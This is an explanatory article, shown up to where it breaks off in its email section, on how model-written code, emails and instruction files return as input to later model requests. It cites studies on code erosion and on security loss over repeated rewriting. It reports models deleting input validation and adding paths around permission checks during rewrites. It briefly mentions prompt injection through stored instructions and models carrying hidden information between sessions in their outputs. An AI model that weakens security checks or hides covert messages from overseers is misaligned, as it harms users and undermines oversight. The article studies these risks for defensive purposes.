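# Reingestion of Model-Generated Text in Ordinary Workflows

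## What reingestion is and which assumption it contradicts

Reingestion occurs when text written by a language model returns as input to a later request, other than through the chat history. It happens in ordinary office work. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that converts dates between time zones, checks it and saves it in the project. Later, a colleague pastes the function into a new session with the same assistant and asks for a tidier version. The assistant's input now includes its own earlier output. Nothing in the code marks where it came from, the colleague may not know, and the software handles it as if the colleague had typed it.

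The episode is harmless on its own. It matters because people who build and test systems around language models commonly assume that such episodes do not happen, and some of their methods are sound only if that assumption is true.

### Requests, history and stored text

A language model is stateless. Generating text does not change its parameters (the numbers set during training), and nothing carries over from one call to the next, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A user who wants the model to take an earlier answer into account therefore has to include that answer in the new prompt.

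A chatbot seems to remember because the application around it resends the conversation. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, an application by default sends the full history with each request, including Claude's last response, which it adds as an "assistant" message alongside the "user" messages. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Both companies also offer to store the conversation. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, while Anthropic's version, still in beta, deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. Storage mainly changes who resends the conversation, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier turns as input each time.

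Much of what a model writes leaves the chat, though. People save it as a code file, send it as an email, file it as a ticket or publish it as an article. These artefacts last, and other people and programs reuse them without the conversation that produced them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can return an artefact to a model without anyone pasting it in. When a user asks a question, software searches a document store for passages that match by keyword or meaning, then adds them to the model's input alongside the question before the model answers. OpenAI gives examples of the stores that companies connect in this way: Salesforce for customer data, Zendesk for support data, Confluence for internal processes and Google Drive for business documents. If an assistant drafted a page in one of these stores, a matching question is enough to return that page to a model.

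### A definition

Write M for a model, x₁ for the whole input of one request and y₁ for the output. Reingestion occurs when a later input x₂ contains that output, or something derived from it:

y₁ = M(x₁)
x₂ contains T(y₁), outside conversation history
y₂ = M(x₂)

T stands for whatever happened to the text between generation and reingestion. In the Monday and Friday case, T is copying. It can also be editing, summarising, translating, retrieval, or several of these in a row. For example, a support agent shortens a drafted reply, a program translates it into German, and a search index later retrieves one paragraph. Even exact copying drops the "assistant" label.

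*Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026), the position paper that sets out the problem most directly, notes that text may come back partial, outdated or altered, and may reach a different user or model from the one that produced it. Friday's colleague might paste half the function, or a version that someone has since replaced. The person who knows that the assistant wrote the function, and who checked it only for winter time, is not there to say so.

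### What reingestion is not

Conversation history also returns a model's own words to it, but with a label, and the label affects what the model does with them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places: in the user's message, or in the model's own turn, which the model then continued. Everything else stayed the same. The measure was a "blind spot", defined as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

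If a model reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the mistake appeared to be the user's and in 28% when it appeared to be the model's own, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop between the two. The average across 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, scored 41.4%.

Reingestion puts a model's own mistakes on the user's side of the conversation, but this makes the model only a little more likely to catch them. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct in their own answers, and presented them again as if they came from outside, which is very close to what happens on Friday. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Most of the large gap in the main experiment comes from planted errors, many of them trivial, that the models were well able to spot.

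Keeping a model's past answers in the conversation history often adds little to the quality of its later ones. In tests on real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models, replacing every earlier assistant turn with a one-sentence summary often matched the full history in quality while using about an eighth of the context. Keeping only the latest exchange also often matched the full history in quality. In these conversations, 36.4% of users' turns were self-contained. Old answers can also cause errors. By an automated count, GPT-5.2 carried an error from an earlier answer into about 14% of its turns: an invented fact, wrong code, or a reading of the task that the user had already corrected. When unrelated filler of the same length replaced the earlier answers, none of the retested errors recurred, so they came from the content of those answers rather than their length.

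A chat application can act on this finding by using the labels to identify which text to drop or shorten. An application that receives Friday's paste has no such labels. Even when labels are present, they record a message's place in the exchange and don't prove who wrote it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them themselves.

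Revision loops within a session are closer to reingestion. A coding agent writes a file, runs the tests, opens the file again and corrects it. The text comes back as tool output, without an assistant label. But the session history still contains the command that wrote the file, so both the application and the model have a record of where the text came from. The next session starts without that record. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, begins with a fresh context window, meaning that the model's input contains nothing from earlier conversations unless something loads it.

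Claude Code deliberately reingests some model-written text. Its "auto memory" consists of notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and the tool loads them at the start of every conversation. Those notes are clearly model-written, but the origin of CLAUDE.md, another file the tool loads, is less clear. Anthropic describes it as instructions that the user writes, yet Claude Code also has a command that makes Claude generate a first version. If a team runs this command and commits the result, every later reader, human or model, has reason to take the model-written text for the team's own instructions.

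Training on model output is a different process again. There, y₁ enters the data from which someone makes a new model, and the parameters change. The known danger is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought to wide attention. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out exactly when it occurs in a simplified setting. They repeatedly estimate a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution from a growing pool of samples. In round t a share αₜ of the new batch comes from the current estimate and the rest from the true distribution, and the estimator cannot tell which is which. If the batch has nₜ samples and the pool then holds Nₜ₊₁, the estimate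 converges to the truth exactly when the sum over all rounds of

(1 − αₜ) · nₜ / Nₜ₊₁

grows without limit. Each term is the fresh real data of one round as a share of the whole pool. Any fixed fraction of real data above zero is enough, however small, though convergence becomes very slow as that fraction shrinks.

This reassurance does not apply to reingestion, because it depends on real samples gradually outweighing the errors in generated ones. A single request uses very little text, so there is little to average over. If the only passage that a search returns about refunds is a mistaken one that a model wrote in March, accurate text elsewhere does not offset the mistake. However, reingestion leaves the model unchanged, so deleting or correcting the passage removes the error from later searches (though not from answers people have already saved).

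### The same model, or any model

Reingestion in the strict sense means that a model reads text it wrote itself, while the broad sense includes text written by any model. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because colleagues use different assistants and companies replace their models. For example, Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, but code that Sonnet 4.5 wrote stays in use until someone rewrites it. The distinction matters because some risks arise only when a model reads its own text.

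A model can repeat an error from text that a different model wrote. For example, a false statement in a help article misleads any model that retrieves it. Evidence can also be circular when a model checks a claim against a page that another model wrote from the same claim. Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that someone without authority has placed in its input, doesn't require the two models to be the same either.

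Models can also have a general preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. The models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges preferred them 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favoured their own text by an estimated 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is compatible with no effect. The design had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 3.4 points or more, but could have missed a smaller one.

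Other data do show an effect of a model's own authorship. Żatuchin applied the same test to an older experiment, in which four models answered questions from two passages, one retrieved and one model-written, and found that the models favored their own passages by an extra 14.8 points. But they favored passages from a sibling model almost as strongly. A passage that a model writes to answer a question also tends to restate what the model would have answered anyway, so the models may be favoring passages that agree with them rather than passages they wrote. This is hardly less of a concern for reingestion, because an assistant that retrieves its own earlier opinion from a document store is reading a source that agrees with it.

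Bias in judging is the main risk that depends on the reader and writer being the same model (the strict sense of reingestion), and it varies widely between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) covers 20 models used to grade answers. Eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down, and three showed no clear bias. A designer who knows only that the reader and writer are the same model therefore cannot tell which way its judgement will lean.

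The alteration T also matters here. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms made judges favour their own answers less. When they removed more of the difference in style between the competing answers, the preference came back. They suggest that a model may recognise its text at several levels of meaning, some of which survive a change of wording. Light editing by a colleague therefore may not remove same-model effects.

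Models mostly cannot recognize their own old text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a given text, and they did little better than chance. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models and found more mixed results. Models did better when they compared two texts side by side than when they judged one alone, and better when the text was in a user message than in an assistant turn. Much of their apparent skill came from a tendency to claim whichever text they rated higher, which made them look almost perfect against weaker writers but put them below chance against stronger ones. Reingestion usually presents one text with nothing to compare it to, which is among the harder conditions. The model also has no reason to consider who wrote the text, whereas these experiments asked it to.

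### The never-reingests assumption

Salem and colleagues list everyday workflows in which model output becomes model input again. Coding assistants revise code they wrote earlier, and email tools summarise or answer threads containing messages they drafted. The list also includes customer-support systems, fact-checking and retrieval from document stores. They argue that these workflows make it unrealistic to assume that a deployed model will not receive its own output as input.

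Designers rarely state that assumption, but their practices rely on it, including how they test. Running each input in a test set once and scoring the answers measures the system only if the inputs do not depend on the model. With reingestion they do, because M produced part of x₂. Changing the model therefore changes later inputs too, and a fixed test set does not capture that effect. Errors also stop being separate events. Suppose that one answer in a hundred contains a false statement. If nobody reuses the answers, a thousand requests produce about ten false ones. If one of those ten becomes a help article that the system retrieves five hundred times, the original rate is a poor basis for estimating how many customers read something false.

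The assumption also lets designers treat sessions as independent. If they were, closing a session would end its effects, one user's conversation could not affect another's, and an investigator could explain a bad answer by reading only the request that produced it. None of this holds when a later session reuses a saved artefact. Friday's colleague never saw Monday's session and may not have the right to open it, yet part of that session's output is now in the model's context. Salem and colleagues also showed that someone can make a model carry hidden information from one session to another in its outputs.

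Companies tend to trust stored text according to where it is kept, so they trust an internal wiki or a closed support ticket more than a page from the open web. This made sense when employees who knew the subject wrote every page. It makes less sense when an AI assistant drafted the page and an employee just saved it, and the file's location does not show which happened.

The assumption holds for some systems. If a model sorts incoming letters into five categories and the system keeps only the category number, there is almost no prose for the model to read back later. A company can also keep model output out of its search index if it can identify that output. Turgeman and Tirer note that reliable detection of generated text remains an open problem, so in practice the company has to record the text's origin when it is written.

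It is harder to establish how often the assumption fails than whether it can fail. Salem and colleagues concede that the overall prevalence of reingestion is difficult to quantify. Their case rests on the workflows themselves, supported by estimates of how much code and web text models now write. Those estimates cover what models produce, but reingestion depends on how much of that output a model later reads. The list of workflows is enough to show that a designer needs a reason to rule reingestion out, but it does not give the rate for any particular system, which depends on how text moves through that system and what happens to it on the way.

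## Code written in one session and refactored in another

Code easily ends up back in a model's input because developers keep it in plain text files, which a coding agent (a program in which a model reads files, runs commands and makes edits) opens at the start of almost any task.

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a module that fetches prices from a supplier, and mentions that the supplier's server is slow in the mornings. The model sets a timeout of 30 seconds. The developer runs the module, sees that it returns prices, and commits it to Git. Two weeks later, a colleague starts a new session and asks the agent to speed the module up. The agent reads the file with a tool, and the tool's output becomes part of the model's input. That input includes `timeout = 30` but nothing about slow mornings. The model may well lower the timeout to 5 seconds, and the colleague has no reason to object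 after trying the change in the afternoon.

### What comes back with the code

The code rarely returns alone. The later session may also take in:

- comments and documentation, which describe what the code did when someone last updated them
- tests, which record the behaviour that a person or a model thought worth checking
- commit messages, if the agent looks through the project's history
- review notes, which usually sit on a hosting site such as GitHub, so the agent has to fetch them
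- instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which many tools load automatically

The same model may have written the code, comments, tests and commit message. If it misunderstood the original request, they probably all share the misunderstanding. A model refactoring the code in a later session then finds that the comments, tests and commit message agree with the code, but only because they have the same source.

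The reasons behind the code, such as a constraint the user mentioned in passing, the alternatives the model considered, and any doubts it expressed, mostly stay in the old conversation unless someone wrote them into a comment or a document. The files also don't show which lines a model wrote. Git records an author for every commit, normally the developer who ran the agent. Some tools name the assistant in the commit message, but that credit covers the whole commit, including anything the developer fixed by hand, and it does not appear in the file that the later session opens.

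### A benchmark built on this path

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, measured what happens when an agent repeatedly extends its own code without the conversations that produced it. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality output in large volumes.) An agent first writes a program from a specification. It then receives a new specification and has to extend the program, and so on for three to eight steps, which the researchers call checkpoints. They write each step as

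yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the agent, xᵢ is the new specification, and yᵢ is the workspace (the project's files) at the end of the step. The first workspace, y₀, is empty. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment), and only the working directory carries over. Installed packages, command history and the agent's session data disappear. From the second checkpoint onwards, the agent is therefore working on code it wrote, which is reingestion in the strict sense.

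The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first specification covers only Python files and simple text patterns. Later ones add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints. The agent chooses the internal design, because the specifications define only the program's outward behaviour and the agent never sees the tests.

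Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, mostly in their makers' own coding tools, with a prompt that asked for little more than a program meeting the specification. No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is harsh because each checkpoint repeats all earlier tests, so a single uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint fails every later one. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and the tests of behaviour that the specification spells out at 66.8%. Across all the models, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem.

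### Erosion and verbosity

Test results do not show whether code will be easy to extend, so the researchers also measured its structure. Their first measure starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. Every function f gets a "mass" that combines its complexity with its source lines of code (SLOC):

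mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a CC of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 4 × √16 = 16. The second has a CC of 6 and 25 lines, so its mass is 30. The third, `main`, has a CC of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 72. Only `main` is above the limit, so erosion is 72 ÷ 118, or 0.61.

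The next specification requires three more branches and 13 more lines. If the agent puts them all into `main`, that function reaches a CC of 15, a length of 49 lines and a mass of 105, and erosion rises to 105 ÷ 151, or 0.70. If the agent puts them in a separate function instead, erosion falls to about 0.54. The hard limit at 10 also makes the measure easy to satisfy. Splitting the original `main` into two functions with CCs of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero without changing the number of branches in the program.

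The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 rules for wasteful code or duplicate other code in the project. A line that does both counts once. The rules cover habits such as creating a variable that is used only once.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function of 38 lines with a CC of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92, and its mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used a standard Python library to read command-line options, while the last read seven options by hand, with the same pair of branches repeated for each.

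Code that people write also declines, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 commits from each of 473 public Python repositories. Average verbosity was 0.19, against 0.44 for the agents' code, and average erosion was 0.34 against 0.68. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories that had enough history to show a trend. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Per step, the agents' verbosity grew almost seven times as fast as the human repositories', and their erosion five times as fast. But the steps are not equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the work between two sampled commits could be almost any amount. The difference in levels is more convincing because it hardly depends on the kind of project. Hobby repositories averaged 0.33 for erosion and the most popular ones 0.37.

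Asking for better code helped at the start. One alternative prompt listed bad habits to avoid and reduced erosion by 34% to 58% across three GPT models. Another required a plan before any code. With either prompt, quality started higher but usually declined at much the same rate. GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits was the only combination whose code improved from start to finish. Both prompts cost about 12% more per checkpoint and lowered the average strict score by two to four percentage points.

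Two things limit what these results show about reingestion. Orlanski and colleagues had no comparison group that kept its conversations, and none that extended somebody else's code, so the decline could come from losing the reasons behind earlier code, from the models' habits, or simply from adding features to a growing program. Erosion also barely predicts whether the next session will succeed. Its correlation was −0.02 with passing the next checkpoint and 0.17 with the cost of that checkpoint. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50.

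### Newer models

The data company Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, publishes later results. By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed several models newer than those in the paper:

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Current checkpoint's tests only | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
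| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Human repositories (average) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, but it leads GPT-5.5 by only three checkpoints out of 196. Verbosity has improved much more, and Astra's is now below the human average. Erosion has not improved in the same way, and every newer model on the list scores between 0.47 and 0.79. Extra effort made Opus 5.5's code much less eroded, but it cost four times as much and its strict score was slightly lower.

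Training may be partly responsible for verbosity. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve model-written code, cites evidence that training on human preferences rewards longer answers and that a common reinforcement learning method is biased towards length. Neither finding comes from work on code quality, so the link to verbose code is plausible but not established.

### Measuring the code as the agent writes it

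Specific measurements largely stopped the decline, whereas general advice in a prompt did not. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. Each time the agent changed a file, a program measured the edited functions and added a short message to the model's input. The message listed every edited function with a CC above 6 and included a request to bring it under that limit. A control group received reminders equally often, but without the measurements.

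With reminders alone, final erosion was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, it was close to zero for all three. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.38, to 0.05. The improvement lasted across checkpoints, even though each new session started without the old conversation. The method suits reingested code because it works the same way regardless of who wrote the code or why.

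Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as expected from the arithmetic above. Chapados and colleagues checked this by merging functions used only once back into their callers. After that, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Refactoring also made the code somewhat simpler, with 14% to 21% less branching in total.

The simpler code was no more correct. When agents received complexity reports together with reports of untested lines, their pass rate on the hidden tests was 1.7 percentage points lower on average (interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second statistical analysis of the same runs suggested a small drop. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler structure to help in much larger projects, where complexity does more harm, but no current benchmark is long enough to test that.

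### Security over repeated rewriting

Two experiments tracked security instead of structure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java code samples that had passed expert review and static analysis (automatic scanning for known patterns of faults). GPT-4o rewrote each sample ten times, with each output serving as the next input and no human changes in between. The researchers ran this process once for each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions in total: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better.

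The paper reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds but does not give the baseline, which cannot be the original samples because they had no known vulnerabilities. The averages are easier to interpret. Samples had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for features led to the most vulnerabilities, 158, and requests for better security led to the fewest, 38.

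In one chain, the original code used parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the database command so that attackers can't insert their own commands. The researchers asked only for general improvements. By the second round GPT-4o had simplified the queries and removed the parameters, and by the fourth it was building commands by joining pieces of text.

Part of the rise in vulnerabilities may just reflect growth in the code. Vulnerability counts correlated with code complexity (0.64), and a larger program has more places for faults.

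*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment that paired 24 small Python and Java programs with four kinds of request, giving 96 chains of ten rounds each. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to the scanner Semgrep. The figure was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to strengthen security. Later runs counted only serious vulnerabilities, which increased in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

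The two experiments may not both have removed the conversation. Chen and colleagues define a round as producing a new program from the current program and the next task. This definition doesn't include earlier turns, so it matches reingestion. Shukla and colleagues write only that each output became the next input, so GPT-4o may also have seen its previous answers as assistant turns. The difference could matter because models respond differently to an error in their own turn than to the same error in a user's message.

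Neither team compared chains with and without the conversation, so their results do not show how much of the harm, if any, comes from losing it. The results are evidence that a model tends to weaken the security of code when it keeps rewriting it without human review. In ordinary projects, unlike in both experiments, people usually look at the code between sessions and ask for something more specific than another improvement.

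### Safeguards between rounds

Chen and colleagues then tried several safeguards on GPT-5-Nano. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge hidden degradation, meaning weakened defences that a scanner does not report, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o.

Without any safeguard, hidden degradation occurred in 12.5% of chains. The rate was 20.8% when the system scanned the code after every round and rejected changes that raised new warnings, and 22.9% when it required only that the tests pass. With both requirements, the rate was again 12.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempts larger changes. Their data do not support this well, because the amount of changed code was about the same with scanning (71,348 lines) as without it (71,998).

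The increase itself is also uncertain. The percentages correspond to 12 and 20 chains out of 96, and a gap of eight could be due to chance. The experiment does show that scanning can keep the scanner's count of serious vulnerabilities from rising in any chain without any sign that hidden faults have decreased.

Explicit constraints worked much better. Before each round, the full system listed the defences in the current code, such as functions that validate input, permission checks and parameterised queries. It then rejected any new version that lost an important one and gave the model a description of the problem. Hidden degradation fell to 2.1%, or two chains. However, only about 77% of the tasks went through, because the system kept the old version when repeated attempts failed. The list of defences restores the information that a particular check is there on purpose, which is otherwise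 lost with the conversation.

### What tests, compilers and reviewers catch

Most teams check code before it becomes the input to another session. A compiler rejects code with invalid syntax or mismatched types, and tests catch changes to the behaviour they cover. Reviewers also remove a lot of code. Orlanski and colleagues note that they routinely strip redundant methods from code that agents submit.

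With such checks in place, models can improve a codebase. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (Smolić, Brčić and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines that had grown out of a prototype and had no consistent tests. Models first wrote 382 tests, then reorganised the application under rules that barred them from changing the tests except in rare cases, such as a renamed variable. Later sessions read the rules and plans from files, so some of the reasoning carried over. The share of code in the part that handles page addresses fell from 96% to 29%, with the rest in separate layers for features and shared components.

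The average complexity of a function fell slightly, from 2.24 to 2.13. But there were many more functions, so the total number of branches rose by roughly 16%, in line with the growth in the code. The refactoring improved the code's organisation but did not make the application simpler overall.

Nearly 40% of the unit tests that the models produced on their own were ineffective. They ran the code, which counted towards the coverage target, but did little to detect faults. Smolić and colleagues identified these tests through mutation testing, which deliberately introduces faults into the code to see whether any test fails. A developer also reviewed each completed batch. Without these checks, the team would have had a large, passing test suite that offered much less protection than it appeared to. The team also accepted only tests that passed on the existing code, so if the application already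 contained a bug, a test could have enforced it as correct behaviour.

The wider evidence on refactoring is similarly mixed. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that models reduced code smells (signs of poor design, such as overlong functions) by up to 89%, but also often produced faulty code, struggled with complex changes and misunderstood what developers wanted. The studies define accuracy too differently for an overall success rate to mean much. The most common refactoring in them is moving part of a function into a new function, which is also how agents lowered their erosion scores.

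The faults that get past all these checks tend to be things that are no longer in the code. Chen and colleagues give three examples:

- Asked to simplify some code, a model deleted a function that validated users' input. The database queries were still parameterised, so neither of two scanners raised a new warning.
- Asked to improve performance, a model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors.
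- Asked to add a shortcut for administrators, a model created a path around the permission check.

All three versions are valid code, and tests would fail only if they covered the missing behaviour. A human reviewer is more likely than a scanner to notice the loss, because version control shows deleted lines next to the new ones. But the reviewer has to know why a line was there, and there may be no one who knows if a model wrote it in a session that nobody kept.

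### Instruction files that models write

Some teams try to pass on such knowledge in instruction files for agents. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. Many coding tools can draft the file from the project's code, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. It used 300 established tasks from popular Python projects and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks with no file and with a model-written one. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

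Model-written files lowered the success rate in five of the eight settings. The average drops were only 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). Developers' files raised success by 2.4% compared with no file, which was also not significant (p = 0.21). Developers' files did significantly better than model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and each agent attempted each task only once, so the result needs repeating. The cost increase from model-written files is much clearer, at 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones.

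The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files. Attackers can also exploit this readiness to follow stored instructions. The project overviews in most of the model-written files did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Files from stronger models were no more reliable, improving results slightly on one set of tasks and worsening them on the other.

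A likely explanation is that a model writing the file from the code can include only what the code already shows, which the next agent can read for itself. A developer can add what the code leaves out. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend omitting model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements not stated elsewhere in the project. A note about the supplier's slow mornings would qualify.

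## Emails drafted, summarised and answered by assistants

Unlike a code file, every email names a sender. When an employee sends a message that an assistant wrote, the header correctly shows who sent it, but people and models that read it later will usually treat the employee as its author.

### One thread, from first draft to late arrival

Suppose Lena works for a supplier of stone worktops and uses Outlook with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Omar fits kitchens and uses Gmail with Gemini, Google's assistant. After they have exchanged a dozen messages, Lena asks Copilot to tell Omar that his worktops should arrive on 12 March if the quarry releases the stone this week, and that the cabinets need to be level by then.

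According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, Copilot drafts emails from the user's prompt together with the context of the thread and information from the organisation. If Copilot wrote some of Lena's earlier messages, its input already includes text it generated, under her name.

Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook* describes how a user reads the generated draft, selects "Keep it", edits the text and sends it. None of these steps adds a note that Copilot wrote the text. The only label mentioned is the draft's sensitivity level, which concerns confidentiality rather than authorship and may rise if the generated text is more sensitive than the existing draft.

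According to Google, Gmail's drafting tool, "Help me write", also takes details from the user's other emails and Google Drive files without explicit instructions. A "Sources" button shows the user which emails and documents the tool used, but the recipient gets only the finished email.

Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) introduced drafts that match the tone and style of emails the user has already written. If the user has been sending Gemini's drafts for months, Gemini wrote some of those emails, so the model may be learning the user's style from its own writing. Google's descriptions of the feature do not mention excluding such emails.

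Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of enterprise users who use "Help me write" in Gmail or Google Docs accepted Gemini's suggestion. The figure covers only people who had already chosen to use the tool, and it does not measure what share of emails a model wrote or how much users changed the drafts before sending them.

Omar opens the thread on his phone. Gmail's app automatically shows a summary when it might help, for example on a long thread, and updates it when people reply, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail can now automatically show Gemini summary cards* (2025). The model's input is the conversation, including the message Copilot drafted. Its summary, "Worktops arrive on 12 March", leaves out the quarry and the cabinets.

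Summarising is the one step where the reader can see that a model wrote the text, because Gmail labels the result an "AI Overview" and Outlook labels it "Summary by Copilot". Summaries are also the text least likely to last. In a notice about one-click summaries in Outlook, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that it does not keep a summary permanently unless the user saves it. A summary therefore comes back to a model mainly when someone copies it into something else, and once pasted into a new email it is ordinary text from the sender. Bowdoin College's *Use Microsoft Copilot to Summarize Emails* advises staff to remove private details before forwarding a summary.

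To reply, Omar could ask the assistant to write an answer from the thread. Microsoft's *Draft reply emails using Copilot Chat* describes how Copilot does this in Outlook. It first reviews the thread and highlights the key points, then drafts an answer to them. The model's input would then still include the condition about the quarry. But Omar has read only the summary, so he types, "Thank her and say the fitters are booked for the 12th." Gemini writes, "Thank you for confirming delivery on 12 March. Our fitters will be there that day."

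Lena had not confirmed anything. Omar repeated the summary's mistake in his request, but he used his own words, so software that looked for copied passages would find no link between the two.

A week later, Omar's colleague Jo takes over the job, and Omar forwards her the thread. She can ask an assistant about it instead of reading it. *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026) gives the example of asking for the latest status of a contract, which Gemini answers by combining information from several threads. When Jo asks about the worktops, the model receives Lena's conditional message and Omar's unconditional reply. Models wrote both, but each appears under a person's name. The reply is newer and mentions a confirmation, so a model has some reason to treat it as the current position. The supplier and customer also appear to agree on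 the date, although both emails derive from the same uncertain estimate.

If Omar forwards only the summary, Jo's assistant cannot find the condition. Even the full thread may not be enough if it is very long. According to Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training page on replying to email, Copilot can pass only a limited amount of text to the model, so it may ignore the older messages in a long conversation. It displays a warning when this happens. Those older messages often contain the original terms.

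Copilot in Outlook works only on a person's primary mailbox, so it does not cover shared addresses such as accounts@, and it cannot read some kinds of encrypted messages. Asböck (2026) reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that administrators can also stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material. This control, which also reduces exposure to hidden instructions in incoming mail, is off by default. It filters messages by where they came from, so it would stop Lena's Copilot from using Omar's reply but let it use every email that Copilot had drafted for her colleagues.

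### A fault that exposed sent mail

In early 2026, a fault in Copilot showed clearly that the assistant uses a user's own outgoing email as input. Many companies label sensitive messages "Confidential" and set up a data loss prevention policy, a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. For a few weeks, the rule failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

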